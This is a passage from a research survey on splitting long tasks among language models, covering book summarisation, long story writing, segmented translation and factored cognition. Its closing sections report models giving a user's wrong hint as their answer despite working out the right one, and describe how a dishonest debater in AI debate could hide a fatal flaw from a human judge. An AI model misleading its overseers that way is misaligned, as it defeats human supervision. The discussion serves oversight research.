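A measure of whether a summary's statements agree with the source, regardless of their importance, almost reverses this ranking. On this measure, cited passages alone scored 78.4 for books, and summaries alone scored 57.8. A summary made from quotations can get minor details right and still miss the plot, so a test that checks only agreement with the source can favour the worse procedure.

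Ou and Lapata also checked by hand the claims in several summaries of one novel, *Things We Hide from the Light*. With summaries and extracted sentences, 73% of the claims were correct, compared with 59% for summaries alone and 49% for extracted sentences alone. The first two percentages would fit summaries of 22 claims each, which would then differ by only three correct claims.

The extra text helps when it includes the passage that settles a doubtful point. To correct the invented proposal in the Austen summary, for example, the merge step would need the lines about dancing. A search that uses the faulty summary as its query would look for passages about marriage and might well miss those lines.

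### Reading the book in one go

The experiments so far compare one way of cutting with another. Ou and Lapata also tested a version without cuts, which scored 35.2 on books, below ordinary merging. But that version shortened any text that exceeded Llama's window of 128,000 tokens, and the books averaged 133,000, so many of the summaries were based on only part of the book.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, made a fairer comparison using 47 recent novels of less than 120,000 tokens each. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a profile of each novel's main character, either from the whole book or from pieces of 3,000 tokens. Another model then scored the profile from 1 to 5 for agreement with one based on literary experts' analyses:

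| Procedure | Attributes | Relationships | Events | Personality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.72 | 4.28 | 3.95 |
| Merging | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.38 | 4.09 | 3.69 |
| Updating | 3.66 | 3.47 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.62 |

Reading the whole book gave the best result on every aspect. Merging lost the most on events, while updating lost the most on personality. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reading the whole book preserves the story's coherence and lets the model judge which of the scattered details about a character are essential.

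They also tested how useful the profiles were by having a model read one and choose the character's motive for a decision from four options. It was right 57% of the time with profiles from the whole book, 61% with updating and 52% with merging. There seem to have been about 160 questions, so updating beat the whole book by roughly seven answers, which could easily be chance. Merging's weak result fits its low score on events, which were the most useful part of a profile for this task.

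Yuan and colleagues describe some errors that we would expect cutting to cause. A model with the whole book in view could also make them, so these examples alone aren't enough to show that a cut was to blame. In *The Housemaid's Secret*, a woman shoots a man she believes to be Douglas and later learns that he was someone else. The model missed this twist, so its final account was wrong. *Trust* contains a novel within the novel, whose hero is based on another character in the book, and the model mixed up the two men.

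Famous books make poor tests of cutting because a model may remember what a piece leaves out. Wu and colleagues gave their model a version of *Harry Potter* in which many characters, including Voldemort, had new names. The model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". If the model can supply a name that appears nowhere in its input, it can also fill in from memory what a piece needs from the rest of the book, and the cut will look harmless. It could not do this with an unpublished manuscript.

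A model can even summarise a book more completely from memory than from the text. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics, both with the full text in the context window and with only the title and author. Models acting as judges compared the summaries for completeness, not accuracy, and usually preferred those based on the text. But they often preferred the summaries written from memory for *Ulysses* and for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has nearly half a million words.

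### What remains when nothing is cut

Putting the whole book in the model's context cuts no dependencies and avoids a merge step that would pass on earlier mistakes. The model has both the ladder and the window in its input, but it can still fail to connect them. Recent studies of summaries made from uncut books find several familiar faults.

One problem is uneven coverage. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the full text of 150 novels, then matched each sentence of the models' summaries and of Wikipedia's plot summaries to the chapters it described. The models' summaries skipped 27% of chapters on average, and Wikipedia's skipped 22%. The strongest models skipped fewer, with GPT 5.4 at 17%, even counting summaries it wrote from the title alone.

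Most of the models also gave too much space to the ending. Wikipedia's summaries gave slightly more space to the second half of a novel than to the first. The imbalance was greater in the models' summaries, and greater still when the models had the text rather than only the title. It also tended to be greater in larger models than in smaller ones. This is a milder form of what happened when Claude 2 dropped the first generation from the family story, and it can't be a boundary failure because there were no boundaries.

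Fine detail also remains difficult. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on whole novels, most of them published after January 2025, by asking for summaries that answered questions about particular stretches of the text. The models did worse on specific facts than on broad themes or supporting points, and their performance varied with where the stretch came in the book. Nearly all the models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

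Confusing sentences, which BooookScore measures, are less of a problem now. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked people to rate summaries by five leading models of early 2026 alongside human ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human writers on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those of all five models on informativeness and faithfulness, and readers ranked them higher overall in 66% to 90% of comparisons. These figures combine long novels with four other kinds of material, so the gap for novels alone could differ.

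Hicke et al. and Liu et al. compared models' summaries of uncut books with human summaries, but not with summaries the same models made from divided books. Their results show that models still make false statements and neglect chapters when the book is uncut, but not whether cutting it would now make these failures more or less common. Cutting might help with neglected chapters. Hierarchical merging summarises every piece separately, so a model can't skip the middle of a book at the first level, though a later merge can still drop it. Another possibility is to keep the whole book in the context window and ask for one part of the summary at a time, which would spread the model's attention without separating passages that need to be read together.

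## Writing or translating a long text in parts

A model summarising a novel has the whole text before it starts, but a model writing one creates facts in each chapter that later chapters must stay consistent with. Suppose chapter 2 gives the heroine a brother in Leeds who wasn't in the outline. Nobody could have listed this dependency in advance, but chapter 30 will be wrong if it calls her an only child.

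*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) points out that such facts accumulate roughly in proportion to a story's length. Each new passage has to fit all of them, so the difficulty of staying consistent grows faster than the story does. A 10-chapter story has 45 pairs of chapters that could contradict each other, and a 40-chapter story has 780. Writing is also harder to do in parallel than reading. If two workers write chapters 5 and 6 at the same time, neither can see what the other is inventing, so systems that write long stories mostly work as chains.

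### Outline, chapters and record

Such a system usually starts with an outline of what happens in each chapter. The model then writes the chapters in order, and after each one it updates a running record of characters and events. For the next chapter, it gets the outline and the record, but often none of the earlier prose.

An outline written in advance can't include details the model invents while drafting, such as a brother in Leeds, and the chapters don't always follow the outline. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) measured how closely each chapter followed its plan. The first chapter scored highest, at 73.1%, and scores gradually fell after that. A skipped scene can cause an error elsewhere. If the plan for chapter 6 has a detective find a letter and the model leaves that scene out, the detective may quote the letter in chapter 9 without having read it.

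A model that can't see the earlier prose may also reintroduce a character readers already know, change her name or eye colour, or drop a threat made three chapters earlier. The record can prevent this only if it contains the right details. *Narrative World Model* (2026) gives examples of details a model can lose while still writing an appealing scene, such as who knows a secret or where an object is.

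Updating the record can introduce errors too. Many systems keep it as a summary that the model rewrites after every chapter, and Wan and Chen traced how this changed particular facts. In one fantasy story, a magic stone sings in chapters three and four. In later versions of the summary it hums and pulses, and the version for chapter nine includes the claim that it had never sung for its owner. The model then presented the stone's singing in chapter nine as its first in a long time. The summary was more than 2,600 words long by then, so Wan and Chen blame the repeated paraphrasing rather than a lack of space.

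In another story, whether a person can safely go near a dangerous videotape depends on their birth date. In chapter 14, a doctor says she was born in 1961. The summary later gave her birth year as "approximately 1963", and chapter 39 gives her birth date as 6 February 1963.

### Which errors occur, and how far apart

ConStory-Bench, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Lost in Stories*, is a test of how often such contradictions occur. It has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some give only a premise, while others supply an opening, a plot outline, or a beginning and an ending. An automatic checker looks for errors of 19 subtypes, in five categories. These are the errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5-Reasoning and for two systems that write in many steps, SuperWriter and DOME:

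| Category | Subtypes | GPT-5-Reasoning | SuperWriter | DOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and details | Appearance, names, quantities | 0.061 | 0.255 | 0.591 |
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, missing causes, illogical causes, dropped plot elements | 0.024 | 0.245 | 0.288 |
| World and setting | Rules of the world, social norms, geography | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.068 |
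| Narrative and style | Perspective, tone, style | 0.003 | 0.070 | 0.018 |
| Characterisation | Memory, knowledge, changes in skill, forgotten abilities | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Overall | | 0.113 | 0.674 | 1.033 |

The published categories add up to less than the overall figures. GPT-5-Reasoning had the lowest rate in the study, about one detected error per 11 stories. SuperWriter and DOME ran on different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't show that writing in steps causes errors. Some models that wrote without such a system made more than three errors per 10,000 words.

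Errors of fact and timeline were the most common. Inconsistent characters, which people often worry about in long stories, were much rarer, but this depends partly on how the benchmark classifies errors. In one story a man has blue eyes and later emerald ones, which counts as an error of fact. The characterisation category covers things like forgetting an old friend or losing a skill.

It may also depend on the checker. Wan and Chen used a different model to look for the same 19 subtypes. In stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in a single call, memory errors were the second most common subtype, at 1.10 per 10,000 words, after mismatched quantities at 1.56. Characters who knew things they shouldn't were rare even with this checker, at 0.09. Wan and Chen also note that the benchmark's released code counts each subtype at most once per story, so three characters changing eye colour would count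 as one error.

Li, Guo and colleagues also measured how far each contradiction was from the original fact, as a share of the story's length. The last column converts their averages for seven subtypes into words:

| Subtype | Average distance | In a 9,000-word story |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 31.0% | 2,790 words |
| Dates | 29.7% | 2,670 |
| Characters' memories | 25.4% | 2,290 |
| Quantities | 23.8% | 2,140 |
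| Rules of the world | 23.4% | 2,110 |
| Names | 23.3% | 2,100 |
| Perspective | 4.7% | 420 |

If ten workers each write 900 words of this story, two passages 2,790 words apart will always be in different parts, and two passages 420 words apart will be in different parts a little less than half the time. Showing each worker the last 500 words of the previous part would therefore be enough to let them see a typical change of perspective, such as a slip from "I" to "she". It would not help with a town that moves from the coast to the mountains, so the town's location has to be in the record.

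These are averages, and individual contradictions can be much closer together or further apart. For geography, the averages for single models ranged from 19% to 45%. Most of the systems in the study didn't divide the story among workers, so the original fact was usually in the model's context when it wrote the contradiction. The distances show which facts a cut would separate, but they don't show how many errors the cut would cause.

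### How SuperWriter and DOME plan and remember

In *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, Song (2026) ran the outlining stages of several systems, including SuperWriter, on one shared model. Song describes SuperWriter's outline as a list of paragraphs with required word counts. The system then has the model criticise and revise its own drafts. SuperWriter's outlines ranked first for single chapters but lost some of their advantage for whole books. Across the systems, the ranking of the outlines matched the ranking of the finished texts only moderately. The evidence is weak because the comparison of finished texts used six samples, the model judged its own work, and Song used a reduced version of SuperWriter.

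DOME makes part of its outline during the writing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement*, describe these steps:

1. The model writes a rough outline in five acts, from the opening situation through the climax to the resolution.
2. When it reaches an act, it expands that part of the outline into three detailed plans, taking account of relevant facts from the story so far.
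3. It writes a passage from each plan, again with the relevant facts.
4. After each passage, it extracts the facts and stores them with their chapter number, in a form such as "Nora, hides, key, 3".

The system finds relevant facts by looking up the people and things in the current plan. The model then gives each stored fact up to five points, one each for matching the plan's subject, object, action and event, and one for being potentially useful. Only the highest-scoring facts go into the context.

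Because the detailed plans come late, the brother in Leeds could get a part in act four. But the search depends on what the plan mentions. If the plan has Nora leave the house but doesn't mention a key, the system may not look up where she hid the key, even though the door turns out to be locked. Wan and Chen criticise DOME for this, because the system selects what to retrieve and the model can't request what it needs.

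Wang, Hu and colleagues tested DOME's memory by removing it, using the same model, Qwen1.5-72B, for 20 stories. With the memory, 0.56% of the facts in a story conflicted with others, compared with 4.52% without it. At about 400 facts per story, that is roughly 2 conflicting facts instead of 18. But the version without the memory could look back over only two rounds of conversation, so the experiment shows that DOME's memory is much better than almost none, not that it is better than a good summary.

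### One model, several kinds of memory

A fairer way to judge these systems is to run them on the same model and compare them with that model writing directly. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three models at three minimum lengths, from 3,000 to 12,000 words. DOME had a lower error rate than direct writing in five of the nine comparisons and a higher one in four. Each setting had only 20 stories, so a few errors made a large difference. With Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, DOME's error rate was five times that of direct writing, but this was about six errors in 20 stories compared with one.

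Their own system, ConWriter, did better than direct writing in eight of the nine comparisons, and neither made any errors in the ninth. Before each scene, it lists what must already be true, what has to change and what must not happen. It checks the draft against this list, repairs the sentences that break it, and updates the record only when the scene passes. Removing the running memory raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's error rate from 0.13 to 0.75 per 10,000 words, though the stories were also nearly twice as long.

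Wan and Chen ran a larger comparison, with 100 prompts for most lengths and 50 for the longest. One version wrote chapter by chapter with a rolling summary, as in the story about the stone. Another kept a *tracked state* made up of separate entries:

- a snapshot of each character, including location, relationships, possessions and what the character knows
- past events that the outline doesn't already contain
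- requirements for later chapters, such as a clue that the story still has to explain

After each chapter, the model adds or replaces individual entries, removes the requirements it has met, and leaves the other entries unchanged. When the fantasy story was written this way, each instance of the stone singing got its own entry, so later updates didn't turn the singing into humming. The model can search and reread earlier chapters. NarraWorld, the system in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), also stores each character's beliefs separately from the facts of the world, which could stop the detective from quoting a letter she hasn't read.

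These are the contradictions per 10,000 words in Wan and Chen's comparison:

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 10,000-word stories | GPT-5.6 Luna, 10,000 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 100,000 | GPT-5.6 Luna, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 9.3 | 8.0 | – | – |
| DOME | 16.8 | 11.4 | – | – |
| Chapters with rolling summary | 9.2 | 6.7 | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| Chapters with tracked state | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

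The rates are far higher than those in *Lost in Stories* because Wan and Chen used a different checker and counted every reported contradiction. For the long stories, they counted mainly the contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words, because a checker that has to list every error in a whole novel misses more of them.

Writing a 10,000-word story in chapters did not make it less consistent than writing it in one call. But only the chapter versions had an outline, which may have made up for some of the harm from dividing the story. DOME's results are hard to compare with the others because it ran on a separate set of 20 prompts.

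The longer stories have no single-call baseline. Even at 10,000 words, only 21% of DeepSeek's first single-call attempts came within 20% of the requested length, compared with 74% of Luna's. At 100,000 words, writing in parts was the only option, and the kind of record mattered more than in short stories. For Luna, a rolling summary matched the tracked state in short stories but did clearly worse in long ones. With DeepSeek, the two methods cost about the same for a 100,000-word story, at $1.39 and $1.32.

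Wan and Chen removed parts of the memory to find out which ones helped DeepSeek write 20,000-word stories. Stories written with the full system had 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. Without the tracked state, they had 9.4, even though the model searched and reread earlier chapters much more often to compensate. With the tracked state but no way to search, reread or correct earlier chapters, they had 9.8. With the rolling summary, they had 10.9. The tracked state helped most with the plot and loose ends, while access to the original wording helped with exact details.

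The tracked state can also preserve a mistake. In one horror story that Luna wrote with a tracked state, a priest's superior is Bishop Armitage in the first chapter and Bishop Haldane from the fifth chapter on. The version written with a rolling summary never changed his name. The checker found 15 contradictions in the tracked-state version and 6 in the rolling-summary version. The state also keeps growing. At the end of one story of about 110,000 words, it was about 18,500 words long and held 17 characters, 153 past events and 6 open requirements.

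Wan and Chen did not vary chapter length separately. Their chapters averaged about 1,000 words in the shortest stories and 2,500 in the longest, so the results don't show how long a chapter should be.

### Translating in segments

A translator has the complete original from the start, as a reader does, but also makes choices that later segments have to be consistent with, as a writer does.

Some errors occur because the worker can't see enough of the original. To translate the segment "It was rusty" into German, the worker needs to know what "it" refers to. The pronoun should be *er* for a key, which is masculine in German, and *es* for a lock, which is neuter. Ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply, causes similar trouble. A Russian translation of "I did" usually needs the main verb, which may be in the preceding question.

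Other errors occur because workers translate the same word differently. English "you" can be *tu* or *vous* in French, and a couple who say *tu* in one segment shouldn't switch to *vous* in the next for no reason. Inconsistent terminology can also have legal consequences. If one worker translates "Peak Season" in the Finch contract as *haute saison* and another as *période de pointe*, a French reader may think the contract defines two different periods.

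*When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (Voita et al., 2019) presented early tests for errors of this kind. The tests covered ellipsis, deixis (words such as "you" that depend on who is speaking to whom) and lexical cohesion, which includes translating a repeated name or term consistently. Using context improved translation on all three.

A worker needs different context to avoid each kind of error. The preceding sentences of the original are enough to identify the rusty key, but they don't show whether an earlier worker chose *tu* or *vous*. The worker needs the earlier translation, or a shared list of terms and forms of address, to match that choice.

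Tests of segment length mostly use small models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc2FRC*, had Qwen2.5-7B translate whole documents and pieces of 256 to 512 tokens, with and without the preceding pieces of the original. The scores measure overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100:

| What the model received | Talks, from English | Talks, into English | Chinese web novels, into English |
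|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 25.9 | 35.5 | 18.6 |
| One piece | 30.0 | 35.4 | 19.4 |
| One piece and the one before | 29.8 | 35.3 | 19.1 |
| One piece and the two before | 30.1 | 35.4 | 18.8 |

Cutting the text into pieces clearly helped when the model translated talks from English, but made little difference otherwise. Problems with translating a whole document at once include repeated phrases and a gradual loss of quality. Adding the preceding pieces hardly changed the scores, but the context may still have helped. A wrong pronoun may change only one word in a paragraph, so it barely affects a score based on overlap.

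Wang, Lin and colleagues also describe a measure of term consistency. For each word that recurs in the human translation, it finds the model's most frequent rendering and calculates how often the model used it. If the model wrote *haute saison* three times and *période de pointe* once, the score for that term would be 0.75. A translation that used the same wrong term every time would still score 1.

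They mainly propose keeping all the pieces within a set range of lengths, both in training and in use, because translation quality can fall when a model gets texts of a length it didn't see in training. Cutting a 1,100-token document every 512 tokens leaves a final piece of only 76. Their program looks for sentence breaks that avoid such leftovers, for example by making three pieces of about 370 tokens.

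*DocHPLT* (2025) also found an advantage for medium-sized pieces. It compared models trained to translate one, two, five or ten sentences at a time, or whole documents, from English into Finnish, Icelandic, Korean, Malayalam and Urdu. Ten sentences almost always gave the best results, and consistently better ones than whole documents. In several cases, training on single sentences worked better than on longer texts.

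Long inputs can also lead a model to leave things out. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) cites evidence that even strong commercial models omit significant content when they translate very long documents. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025), Wang, Ding and colleagues found that many open-weight models could not translate documents effectively at the maximum length their makers claim to support. A missing paragraph is a worse error than an inconsistent pronoun, so it makes sense to split books to some extent, even if that breaks dependencies between the parts.

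Comparisons of segment length can also unfairly favour long segments. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) found that language models generally report fewer errors when they judge a whole translated document than when they judge it segment by segment. A study that uses a model as the judge should therefore give it pieces of the same size, regardless of the segment length used in translation.

The best segment length for the strongest models is less clear. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.1 from English and 49.7 into English on the talks, well above Qwen's best scores. But they gave the large commercial models only whole documents, so the results don't show whether cutting the text would have helped or harmed those models.

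## Splitting a question among workers who cannot see the whole

Systems that translate or write long texts try to show each worker as much of the rest of the text as it needs, whereas researchers who study factored cognition hide most of the task on purpose. They hypothesize that people or models can still solve hard problems this way, provided each subtask is self-contained. For example, someone could solve a self-contained part of a physics problem without knowing that it had anything to do with physics.

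Ought took up the idea because it is central to a plan by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called iterated distillation and amplification. Beth Barnes, who has worked with Christiano, explained the plan on the podcast AXRP (2021). A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then divides a harder question and gives the parts to the model. A second model learns to imitate this team, so it can do the team's work alone. Each further round adds a level of delegation. If the hypothesis is right, people can supervise work too large for any one of them, because nobody has to do or check more than a small task.

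The amount of work grows quickly. With two levels of 100 assistants, the person in Ought's thought experiment would have 10,101 sessions of 15 minutes, or about 2,500 hours. But if dividing a problem this finely loses too much, the result will be worse than a conventionally trained model's, and developers will have little reason to use the method.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteers took part in Ought's relay programming experiment. Each worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

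The volunteers spent 48 hours in total on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, and solved four. The organisers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. But 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer, so those problems got at most 50 minutes each. Nobody ran a controlled comparison with solo work. The relay was probably less efficient, but the experiment can't show by how much, or whether practice would have helped.

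The longest chain had 41 people and still failed, partly because one line of code was wrong. The program had to track which digits a number contained, and this line marked the first digit as missing. To find the mistake, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, which was hard to do in ten minutes. Everyone could read the problem and all the notes, but the time limit had much the same effect as a boundary, because players couldn't use what they didn't have time to read.

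One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read them. Handoffs went best when the notes named a self-contained next step. In one problem about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Some players used brackets and strikethrough to show which notes the next person could skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document.

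### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's 2020 experiment hid more from each worker. One person read a whole film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built the best case for that claim as a tree. In the deepest trees, several subclaims supported the claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second person, who had also read the review, added quotations that counted against each step.

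Each judge saw only one step. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was, given its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did. In most proposals for AI debate, by contrast, the judge reads the whole exchange.

Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments. In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted:

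| What supported the main claim | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Subclaims with their own quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

With the deepest trees, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true. It also rejected 14 true ones. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

Recall is low partly because every step must pass. The deepest trees had about four steps on average, so even if each step of a good argument had a 90% chance of passing, only about 66% of good arguments would pass. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed to many of the other rejections.

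The scores in the table are also optimistic, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. Under the best rule for the deepest trees, a step failed if almost any judge put its probability below 23%. When Ought instead required a median judgment of at least 75%, precision fell to 0.60 and recall to 0.25. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment didn't show that the deepest trees worked better than quotations alone, and some judges of the deepest trees saw more text. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and built the trees, so the results may not carry over to arguments from other people.

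### When a quotation misleads by itself

The most instructive mistakes were false claims that passed. Let *S* be the claim, *q* a quotation that supports it and *t* the whole review. In many of these cases,

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

Someone who saw only the quotation would think the claim more likely than not, while someone who had read the review would think it very unlikely. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which gave a judge who saw nothing else good reason to think of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and other parts of the review made this fairly clear, for example by mentioning that one of them had graduated from college.

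The second reader could respond only with quotations of up to 200 characters, while a review might run to 5,000. This is a problem when the evidence against a claim is spread across many small hints. Suppose the judge gives the claim a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the review contains five independent hints that each divide the odds by 1.7. Together the hints reduce the probability to just under 0.1, but any one of them reduces it only to 0.47. Each short quotation therefore leaves the judge unsure, even though the whole review is strong evidence against the claim.

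Missing evidence caused similar trouble. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the gap, and the second reader couldn't point it out because there was no sentence to quote.

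Ought proposed letting the second reader answer with claims as well as quotations. A claim such as "The activists are adults", supported by several quotations, would convey the scattered evidence in one sentence. Ought had not tested this, and it works only if the person writing the reply has read enough to know what is missing.

### What separate contexts keep out

Hiding the rest of a task can also remove information that would mislead a worker. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a model from the same base as Claude 1.3. The goal was to make the model's written reasoning faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can write a sensible explanation for an answer it chose for some other reason, such as a hint from the user.

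In the divided method, the model first writes subquestions. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, it has to find out when each band formed. Separate calls to the model each answer one subquestion without seeing the original question or the other subquestions and their answers. The model can then use the answers to write more subquestions. When it has enough answers, a final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses between the options.

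Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with a version in which the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. To test whether the answer depended on the written reasoning, they planted a mistake in it and counted how often the answer changed. They also added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell:

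| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The version with one context also wrote subquestions but lost the most accuracy to the wrong suggestion, so the protection came from answering the subquestions in separate contexts. A worker that has to find out when Paramore formed doesn't know which answer the user prefers, so it has no reason to adjust the date. The model still sees the suggestion when it writes the subquestions and when it gives the final answer, which may be why some of the effect remained. A different bias, in which the correct option in every worked example was A, had little effect on any of the three methods.

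The separation also withholds useful information. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that no one could answer without the original question, then repeated it and failed again. That probably explains part of the loss in accuracy. Greater sensitivity to planted mistakes shows that the answer depends on the written steps, but it also means that a genuine mistake in one of them is more likely to spoil the result.

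### The same trade-off in newer models

Wrong suggestions still mislead newer models. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that they lowered accuracy on probability problems in every configuration tested. Some strong models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were especially vulnerable to a wrong answer that came with a plausible justification. This is still a reason to keep such suggestions away from workers.

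The final step needs the same protection. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) examined eight cases in which a leading model worked out the right answer to a mathematics problem, noted that the hint it had been given was wrong, and then gave the hint as its answer. Separate contexts for the subquestions wouldn't prevent this if the last worker still received the hint. A system could remove the hint before that step, but someone would have to recognise it as a hint rather than part of the question.

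Giving each worker a separate context also keeps out irrelevant text. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared how models solved a problem alone, alongside a second problem, after a long extract from Shakespeare, and late in a conversation about other problems. The extra context made the models reason more briefly. A worker with a clean context may therefore reason for longer, provided its subtask is independent of the rest.

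Dividing a question can't supply facts that the model lacks, but *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that it helps models answer "I don't know" when those facts are missing. If the date Paramore formed is one of them, asking for it separately makes the gap easier to notice.

Dividing an easy problem may use more tokens without improving accuracy. In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), ordinary step-by-step reasoning solved 93.2% of a set of school mathematics problems with about 400 tokens per problem. A version that planned the work and did it over about five calls solved 92.3% with about 2,400 tokens per problem. Its workers also saw the original question, so the test is weak evidence about what happens when they cannot.

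Results on harder tasks are more favourable, but they depend heavily on how the model learns to divide the work. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes a system that splits reasoning among many model threads. It beat other ways of organising the models in 11 of 12 comparisons, but used a lot of tokens. When the researchers removed the worked examples of how to divide a task from the system's instructions, performance fell by 70% on average.

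*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that subquestions supplied by another model helped models solve problems. But a model that always had subquestions during training came to rely on them and stopped improving.

### A million steps without a mistake

The research group EleutherAI showed how quickly errors build up across steps in an early test with GPT-3. The model had to evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions. Separate calls were used to identify the values it needed and then combine them. With one level of nesting, this method was right 22% of the time, compared with 2.8% for answering directly. With three levels, it was right 0.9% of the time and direct answers were never right, so dividing the task helped, but not enough to be useful.

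*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the errors by using voting on every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. The disks start stacked on one peg and must be moved to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each call to a model makes one move and passes on the information needed for the next. A model that is right 99% of the time would have about a 37% chance of completing even 100 moves without a mistake.

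The system therefore asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. The right move then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, about one move in a million is wrong, so the chance of completing the puzzle perfectly is about 34%. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. The system also discards badly formatted answers, because a formatting error can signal faulty reasoning. It solved the puzzle without a wrong move, using relatively small models.

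This is close to an ideal case for factored cognition. As in the cup game, the next worker needs only the current positions. Meyerson and colleagues also defined in advance what counted as a step, so no model had to work out how to divide the puzzle. The relay programmers needed more than the current state of the work, and their steps were not defined in advance.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one. If judges who see "kids" and "brats" each have a 40% chance of reaching the right conclusion, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of a right decision to about 16%. Adding judges makes a wrong decision more likely, because they all lack the same part of the review.

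### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the experiments so far, the wrong divisions were mostly honest mistakes. But a model in training may be rewarded for convincing people, and dividing a question misleadingly can be one way to convince them. This is a concern for AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and narrow their disagreement to a claim small enough for a person to judge.

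*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model submits a large change to a program, and the other argues that a particular function returns the wrong value. The disagreement narrows to one call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without reading the whole change.

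Debate works this way only if the honest side can find the mistake. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

For example, a fast test can show that a very large number is not prime without finding a divisor. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, splits the possible divisors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a divisor. Both debaters know from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but to identify a false one they would have to find a divisor, which can be practically impossible.

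The same can be done with ordinary logic. Let *F* be a false conclusion and *A* a statement that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
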